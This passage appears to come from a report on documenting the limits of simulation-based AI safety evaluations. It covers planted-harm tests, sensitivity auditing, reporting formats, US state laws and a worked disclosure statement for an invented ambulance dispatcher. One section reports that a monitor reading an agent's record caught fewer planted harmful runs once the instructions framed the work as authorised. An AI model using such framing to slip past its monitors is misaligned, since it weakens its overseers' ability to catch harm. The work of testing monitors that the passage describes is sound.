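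Swapping agents cannot reveal harm to a group that nobody thought to simulate. It also cannot reveal a kind of harm that the simulator has no variable for, such as loneliness in a care home.

### Planting known harms

In a planted-harm test, one team alters copies of the system so that they cause known harms. A second team then runs the usual evaluation without knowing which copies are altered. In the invented test of an AI ambulance dispatcher, one altered copy might end every call that begins with ten seconds of silence, and another might send ambulances to the wrong side of a river. Some copies should stay unaltered so that the teams can also count false alarms.

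Suppose the evaluators flag 12 of 20 planted harms. The detection rate p is 60%, but with only n = 20 harms it is very uncertain. A standard formula for the 95% interval, with z = 1.96, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 39% to 78%. So the evaluation might miss about one such harm in five, or it might miss most of them. If the evaluators had flagged 60 out of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 69%.

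The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is calculated as if the 20 planted harms were a random sample of the harms that matter, but a team of people made them up. Suppose the evaluators found nine of ten late arrivals and three of ten failures with interpreters. The average of 60% is far from the detection rate for either kind. If nobody planted a harm to people who cannot use a phone, the average also provides no information about them. The results are therefore much more useful when the evaluator lists them by kind of harm.

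Setia and colleagues counted how many known harms two judges found. One judged the agent's record and the other judged the files the agent left behind. In two of the three environments, the researchers instructed AI agents to do specific damage by various routes. In the third, people had already labelled the harmful runs. Of the 127 known harms on which both judges gave a verdict, 66 were found by both, 33 only by the judge of the files, 10 only by the judge of the record, and 18 by neither.

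One might hope to estimate the missing 18 without knowing the answer in advance. Ecologists do something similar when they catch animals twice and count how many turn up both times. If the judges' successes were independent, the total would be roughly

99 × 76 / 66 = 114,

where 99 and 76 are the numbers that each judge found. The judges found 109 between them, so this method predicts that they missed 5 harms, far fewer than the actual 18. It probably fails because a harm that is hard for one judge tends to be hard for the other. Using two checks is still worthwhile, but their agreement is weak evidence that they have found everything.

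Setia and colleagues also kept an agent's harmful actions the same and changed only the instructions around them. The judge that read the record flagged four of six runs before they added a passage presenting the work as authorised, and one of six after. The judge that read the files flagged all six both times. With so few runs the change could be chance, but the result is a good reason to plant some harms that come with a plausible excuse.

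This testing mainly takes labour. Somebody has to design each harm, keep the altered system away from real people, and confirm that the harm happened. Running the evaluation may be cheap or fairly expensive. For Setia and colleagues, judging the files cost about 51 cents a run with GPT-4.1 and less than 4 cents with a DeepSeek model.

Planted harms are often cruder than real ones, so the detection rate for planted harms may overstate how many real ones the evaluation would catch. The team that plants them may also share the evaluators' blind spots, which is a reason to ask the people who helped write the harm list for suggestions. Failed attempts to plant a harm are also worth recording. If the engineers cannot find a way to make the simulated dispatcher harm a person who never calls, they have found a harm that the simulator cannot represent.

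### Comparing with real incidents

Real incidents include harms that neither team would have thought of. The evaluator collects reports about similar systems, or about people doing the same job, and checks whether the evaluation would have given a worse result for a system that caused each incident. Sometimes the answer is clear without running the simulator. For instance, a grid simulator with five-minute steps cannot reproduce the Iberian blackout. In other cases, the evaluator has to rebuild the incident as a scenario.

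Incidents that the designers used to write the scenarios make a poor test, because the evaluation will detect them. A better test uses incidents set aside from the start or ones that happened after the simulator was finished.

This check can be slow and expensive. Companies may refuse to share their records, and a report may omit the details needed to rebuild the event. The check also works only if somebody noticed and reported the harm. A new kind of AI system may have no incidents yet, and past accidents caused by human drivers or dispatchers will not include mistakes that only an AI would make.

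### Varying numbers and structure together

In a *sensitivity analysis*, an evaluator varies a model's uncertain assumptions to measure how much the result changes and which assumptions cause the change. Many people vary one assumption at a time and leave the rest at their usual values. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, compare this to testing a scaffold made of several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time.

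Suppose a simulated driver hits the car in front only when both distracted and following too closely, and the usual settings include neither fault. An evaluator who adds only distraction or only short gaps will see no crashes.

Statisticians measure this by dividing up the variance of the result Y. The share due to an input Xᵢ on its own is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of that input. Let X₁ be 1 if the driver is distracted and 0 otherwise, let X₂ be 1 if the gap is short, and let Y = X₁X₂ be 1 if there is a crash. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then Var(Y) = 3/16 and Var(E[Y | X₁]) = 1/16, so S₁ = 1/3. By symmetry S₂ is also 1/3. The remaining third is due to the combination.

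A simulator's structure can be wrong as well as its numbers. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, recommend varying "variables, mathematical relationships and boundary conditions" at the same time. In a traffic simulator, the evaluator could switch between two models of driver behaviour, include or exclude cyclists, and extend the map from the motorway to the side streets. If one of these changes alters the verdict, that modelling choice deserves as much attention as the AI system.

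The number of runs grows quickly with the number of choices. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, so at 1,000 runs each the evaluator would need more than a million runs. A random sample of 100 combinations needs about a tenth as many and may show which choices matter most. Programming the alternatives often takes longer than running them. According to the 2012 paper, the analysis also works only if the evaluator has identified every source of uncertainty, which is usually impossible to prove.

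For this reason Saltelli and colleagues proposed *sensitivity auditing*, in which people examine the whole process of building and using a model as well as its numbers. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) includes motives, power relations, hidden assumptions and norms in its scope. There are seven rules, not all of which apply to every model:

1. Check whether someone is using the model to impress or confuse people.
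2. Hunt for assumptions.
3. Look for results that rest on poor or falsely precise inputs.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Be transparent.
6. Do the right sums, which means checking that the model addresses the right problem.
7. Focus on the main question, and explore all the assumptions together.

A review of a Dutch study on power lines shows how many assumptions a deliberate search can find. The government had asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead lines would cause if the statistical link between them were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about 110 in total. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the institute's report had not stated. Experts, including some from the institute, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the answer.

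The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The causal link itself, which the government had asked the institute to assume, was the main one. If there is no such link, the right answer is zero, and adjusting the other numbers would not reveal that. The most troublesome assumptions were already built into figures the institute borrowed from other fields. A team that reuses someone else's simulated drivers or infection rates faces much the same problem.

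Saltelli and colleagues want the auditors to include anyone who wishes to help resolve the issue, with or without formal qualifications. This requires workshops, access to documents, and modellers willing to answer awkward questions. The auditors may have interests of their own, so they too should give reasons for their objections. Auditors can uncover a missing group or a doubtful motive that no computer run would show, but they cannot measure how much harm the omission hides. Measuring that still requires changing the simulator or collecting evidence from outside it.

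## Writing the choices into the evaluation report

After running these checks, an evaluator knows much about which harms the test could not have found, but the official who decides whether to use the system knows only what the evaluator wrote down. The evaluator therefore uses the disclosure statement to list the untested harms, the representational decisions that left them untested, and the reasons for those decisions. Several existing formats cover parts of this statement.

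### What existing formats reveal

Ecologists have had the most practice at describing simulators, because they often simulate animals individually and cannot describe such models in a few equations. In 2006 they introduced a format called ODD, for "Overview, Design concepts, Details". *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) divides a description into seven elements. Modellers start with the model's purpose, the things it contains and the order of events, and end with enough detail for somebody else to rebuild the program.

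The checklist in *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020) comes close to what a safety evaluator needs. Modellers list the kinds of entity in the model and explain why they included them and, if relevant, why they left others out. They also have to define their terms, as a safety evaluator should define "safe". A modeller predicting a community's "vulnerability to flooding", for instance, should specify whether that means drowning, travel delays or damage to property.

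However, a modeller can follow ODD correctly without revealing that a group was left out. The format calls for a list of *state variables*, which distinguish one entity from another of the same kind or change over time. Grimm gives the example of sex, which is a state variable if the model contains males and females, but not if it contains only females. By the same rule, if every simulated caller speaks fluent English, language does not appear in the list. Readers would learn of the omission only if the modeller explained the choice, which ODD recommends but does not require.

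A companion format called TRACE covers the reasons for the choices and the testing of the model. *Assessing the quality of land system models* (Brown, Millington and Rounsevell, 2023) describes TRACE's six steps, which run from judging the input data and the model's concept to comparing the model's output with other evidence. The paper also coined the word "valibration" for repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers until it matches the data and then calling it validated, a habit that TRACE should discourage.

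Developers of AI systems more often use *model cards*, short documents that accompany a trained model. One template has fields for intended uses, metrics, and "factors" that affect performance, such as demographic groups. But a model card describes the AI system and has no field for the simulated people around it during a test.

Salesforce adapted the format for the software behind the AI Economist. Salesforce's *The First Simulation Card for Ethical AI Simulations* explains that designers can build bias into simulated scenarios on purpose or by accident. According to VentureBeat, the card has sections for modelling assumptions, metrics, ethical considerations and caveats. NVIDIA, which distributes the software, links to a second card for a COVID-19 simulation. For simulated economies, *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*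 (2022) recommends that anyone who presents an AI's economic policy state the reward function behind it.

The newer standards for AI evaluations are stronger on scoring. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to design *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. An evaluator who uses a simulator could adopt these practices unchanged.

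*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lets readers trace a headline score back to its source. For example, they can find that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version, as tested by one organisation. In a simulated evaluation, the same approach would let readers trace the verdict "the car is safe" back to the scenarios, groups and outcomes it was based on.

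| Format | Agents | Groups | Outcomes | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Yes, with optional reasons for leaving others out | Only traits that vary within the simulator | Outputs that answer the model's question | No field for a pass mark |
| TRACE | Reasons for the main design choices | Only if the modeller discusses them | Comparison of output with evidence | Not its purpose |
| Model card | No | Yes, under "factors" | Yes, under "metrics" | No separate field for weights |
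| Simulation Card | Under modelling assumptions | Under modelling assumptions | Yes, under "metrics" | Only if the designers explain the metrics |
| STREAM | The threat, but not the people at risk | No | Scores and their uncertainty | Scoring method, and which scores would rule out a danger |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Only if the benchmark scores them separately | Yes, for each metric | Path from the headline score to its parts |

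An evaluator could combine these formats, but few designers of safety tests provide even the basic information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 34% specify which risks they cover or leave out. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and the designers of just 14 justify the distinction by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

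A new form for every kind of test would probably make matters worse. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist for tests of off-the-shelf AI models but favors adding it to the reporting guidelines that researchers already use. A disclosure statement can likewise be a section of a model card or safety report.

### What the law asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also describe how they define and assess the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The section setting out these duties does not require them to state an evaluation's assumptions or the harms it could not detect. A developer could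 probably comply without reporting which people its simulator included.

The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI dispatcher that delayed ambulances in 300 separate calls would fall outside this definition, however many patients died.

Two of the law's provisions would still be useful in a disclosure statement. A developer who blacks out part of a published document must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This might keep a company from presenting a narrow test as a broad one, though the law does not mention that case.

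New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its amended form in March 2026, imposes a similar duty. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not require third-party audits.

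Illinois does require audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law, SB 315, also includes rules on publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits begin in 2028 and describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. If the laws are that similar, New York and Illinois probably leave the same gap as California. An auditor who checks compliance has no reason to object to a missing list of omissions unless the law or the developer's own safety framework requires one.

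In Europe, parts of the AI Act also require developers to assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). McCaslin and colleagues note that tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a general duty to test for risks and report the results does not by itself require developers to explain whom or what a simulator leaves out.

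*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. One such assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the system could cause harm. Another is that a system that fails a practice task would also fail the dangerous task that the practice task represents. If the justification were inadequate, development would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot be justified today, especially for AI systems that act on their own, so their rule could halt much of the work on advanced AI. Requiring developers only to list their assumptions would be easier to pass into law but would prevent less.

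Some developers already disclose more than these laws require. Anthropic, for example, reported who played the targets in its influence test and the likely direction of the error in its newer cybersecurity exercises. A full statement for the influence test would also specify which kinds of voter the simulated targets represented, and why.

Developers also change published tests. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark into open questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such a change can improve a test, but point out that outsiders cannot follow the change unless the developer documents it well. The same applies when an evaluator changes the default drivers in SUMO.

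### A statement for the ambulance dispatcher

A disclosure statement needs nine fields. The table fills them in for the invented city that tests an AI ambulance dispatcher on 10,000 simulated calls.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | To help the city council decide whether the dispatcher may answer all emergency calls without a human operator |
| Harm list | 31 harms, which residents, ambulance crews and a deaf people's association helped to write before the city chose the simulator. The evaluation can detect 19 of them. The appendix lists all 31. |
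| Included and excluded | *Included:* calls based on last year's records, with time, place, severity and need for an interpreter; response times. *Excluded:* people who cannot use a phone; major accidents; the dispatcher's effect on hospital queues; ambulances that neighbouring districts lend at busy times; survival |
| Weights and thresholds | Every call and every minute count equally. The dispatcher passes if the mean response time is 10 minutes or less. |
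| Reason for each exclusion | *People who cannot phone:* no data, and the city preferred an earlier launch to a three-month survey (data and priority). *Major accidents:* two weeks of extra programming (cost). *Hospital queues:* the hospitals would not share their records (data). *Borrowed ambulances:* rare, so the team put other work first (priority). *Survival:* no link between call records and hospital records (data) |
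| Likely direction of the error | The first three exclusions make the dispatcher look safer than it is. Leaving out borrowed ambulances makes it look slower. The effect of leaving out survival is unknown. |
| Checks run | Separate means: 13.5 minutes for calls that need an interpreter, 9.5 for the rest. Planted harms: the evaluators found 12 of 20, but only 3 of the 10 that involved interpreters. |
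| Who decided | The head of the ambulance service set the 10-minute limit. The simulation team chose the exclusions. Two residents objected to leaving out people who cannot phone. |
| Claims the result does not support | That the dispatcher is safe for people who cannot phone, or that it can cope with a major accident |

The 13.5 minutes is a harm that the evaluation found, so it belongs next to the verdict on the report's first page as well as among the checks. A disclosure statement is for harms that nobody could test, and an evaluator who moves a bad result there is hiding it.

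Under the entry on weights, small savings for many callers can offset a long delay for a few. Saving 9,700 callers about 7.4 seconds each would cancel out the extra 4 minutes for each of the 300 who need an interpreter. The company could make interpreter calls 4 minutes slower and all other calls 8 seconds faster, and the mean would improve. Council members should know they are making this trade-off, even if some of them might accept it.

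Readers also need to know how often each situation occurs in real life. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old model that refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content. They multiply the share of requests it did not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For self-harm, this gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one message in 90,000. For sexual content, it gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about one in 110. The failure rates differ by a factor of 7, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. This calculation ignores severity, so the rarer failure may still be the worse one.

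Evaluators will probably find the reasons hardest to write. "No data" is seldom a complete reason, so they should also name the best alternative and explain why the team rejected it. In the example, the city could have had a survey in three months but decided that launching earlier mattered more.

An evaluator can often go beyond the direction of an error and calculate how large an omission would have to be to reverse the verdict. Let n be the number of recorded calls, m their mean response time and T the limit. Suppose k more people never get through, and the evaluator counts each of them as waiting w minutes. The overall mean reaches the limit when

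k = n(T − m) / (w − T).

The dispatcher's mean was 9.62 minutes. If each missing person counts as a wait of 60 minutes, then k = 10,000 × 0.38 / 50 = 76. The city does not know how many people fail to get through, but fewer than one missing person for every hundred recorded calls could turn a pass into a fail. The choice of 60 minutes is a value judgment, because some of these people may never get help. At 30 minutes, k rises to 190.

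With this number, the evaluator can replace a vague sentence with a usable one. The vague version is familiar from many reports:

> The simulation may not capture every aspect of real-world emergency response.

A usable version would be:

> The simulator contains only recorded calls, because the city has no data on people who cannot use a telephone. The dispatcher would fail if, for every 10,000 calls, more than 76 such people each waited an hour for help. The result does not show that the dispatcher is safe for them.

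The first sentence could appear in a report on any dispatcher or, with two words changed, in one on a self-driving car. A council member who reads the second version learns who is missing, why, and what to find out next.

### Length, secrecy and responsibility

No statement can list everything a simulator leaves out. The ambulance simulator has no birdsong or council elections, for example, and the statement doesn't need to mention them. The harm list sets a reasonable limit, because the evaluator has to explain an omission only if it hides a harm on the list. If a reader thinks of another harm, the evaluator can add it to the next version.

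Even so, length is a problem. According to Grimm and colleagues, a typical ODD description is 5 to 10 pages long, and descriptions of very complex models are more than 30 or 40. Authors often put them in a supplement, which reviewers may read less carefully. Grimm and colleagues recommend writing the full description first and then a short summary for the main text. For a safety evaluation, the summary could start with the omissions most likely to reverse the verdict and leave the complete list to an appendix.

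Describing inherited choices also takes up space in the report. Modellers who reuse part of an older model may not need to describe it all again, and Grimm and colleagues provide guidance for describing a modified model. An evaluator who uses CARLA could similarly cite its documentation and describe only the changes, but would still have to explain why CARLA's pedestrians are adequate for the particular test.

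Developers may worry that a detailed statement will help competitors or people who want to cheat. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A carmaker that knows a test includes no wheelchair users can neglect them without lowering its score. But a carmaker that runs its own simulator already knows what the test leaves out, so secrecy would mostly keep this from regulators and the public. When an outside body runs the test, it can publish the groups and outcomes covered and keep the exact scenarios secret.

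Some details are dangerous to publish. A grid operator, for example, should not publish a list of failures its controller has never faced if a saboteur could use the list. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. This works only if readers trust the body and it has enough time and access to check the claims.

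A company can also use disclosure as an excuse. It might list 12 harms it did not test for, sell the dispatcher anyway and blame the city for not reading the list. Patients are in an even weaker position than the city, since hardly any of them will have read the report when they need an ambulance.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sensibly divides responsibility between the provider of a system and the organisation using it. The provider should supply evidence of what the system can do and of its known limitations. The organisation has to justify using it in a particular place, for particular people and for a particular decision. Both should rely on the system only as far as the evidence supports, and completing a checklist does not establish that the evidence supports the claim.

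Before voting on the dispatcher, the council should record what it will do about each serious untested harm. It could keep human operators for calls that need an interpreter, send someone to check hospital records for patients who arrived late without an ambulance, or postpone the launch until the survey is finished. If it chooses to do nothing, the record will at least show who made that decision.

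### Whether documentation works

The evidence on whether people fill in such forms is discouraging. Reuel and colleagues examined public reporting on 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the information their scheme called for was available. Reporting on 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results, the outside organisations supplied 16.6% of those details and the developers none.

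These figures may make reporting look worse than it is. The scheme is new, so most authors could not have followed it, and Reuel and colleagues gathered the information automatically from existing databases and documents. Some details may exist in places their software did not search, but an official trying to interpret a score would have trouble finding them too.

Reuel and colleagues collect information automatically because evaluators have made little use of forms they have to fill in by hand. This is practical for test settings and scores, but it cannot capture the reason for leaving out people who cannot phone, because software can only collect what somebody has already written down. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before and during a test to other tools, such as *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their plans before they see any results.

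Simulation modellers have struggled with documentation for longer. In *Ecological models supporting environmental decision making*, Schmolke, Thorbek and colleagues first proposed TRACE and found that the elements of good practice had long been known and widely ignored. More than a decade later, Brown and colleagues concluded that efforts to standardise the evaluation of land-use models had limited effect. They cite one review in which 31% of model applications reported no validation, and another in which 55% of models of human behaviour reported none.

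ODD has done better, with 2,258 citations of its original paper by November 2019. But the share of agent-based modelling papers that use it has grown significantly only in the life sciences, and Grimm and colleagues admit that some descriptions are "sloppy" or incomplete. They think one cause is that modellers describe the model they have in mind rather than the program they wrote. An evaluator could make the same mistake by writing that the simulator "includes pedestrians of all ages" when its children are scaled-down adults.

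All these findings concern whether people document their work. There is much less evidence on whether officials decide differently after reading about an omission. A government could test this cheaply by giving two groups of officials the same evaluation report, one with a disclosure statement and one without, and comparing their decisions.

Writing the statement may help even if few people read it. ODD began as a way to describe finished models, but some research teams now use it during design because explaining a choice makes them consider alternatives. Brown and colleagues similarly see critical thinking as the main benefit of a formal procedure. An evaluator gets this benefit only if they start the statement before the simulator is finished, while a missing group can still be added.

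Schmolke and colleagues suggest that modellers may ignore good practice because decision-makers are not involved, modellers have little incentive to follow it, and they use inconsistent terms. Officials can get involved and create an incentive by refusing to consider reports without a statement and by sending back sentences that would fit any other system. Statements may still become boilerplate over time, but numbers, named decision-makers and recorded objections are harder to copy from the last report.

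### Questions for a report without a statement

A reviewer who receives a report with no disclosure statement can ask the evaluator for the same information:

- Which decision is this result meant to support, and which result would have led to a different decision?
- Who could the system hurt, and did anyone write this down before choosing the simulator?
- If the system did hurt them, which recorded number would change, and would it change enough to alter the verdict?
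- Which people, places and events does the simulator leave out, and which of these gaps came with the software?
- How many of the simulated encounters involved each group, and what was the result for each group separately?
- Who chose the pass mark and the weights, and does that person gain if the system passes?
- Has this evaluation ever caught a harm that somebody planted or that happened in real life?
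- Which single omission would be most likely to reverse the verdict, and what would it cost to fix?
- Who will look for the untested harms once the system is in use, and who can switch it off?
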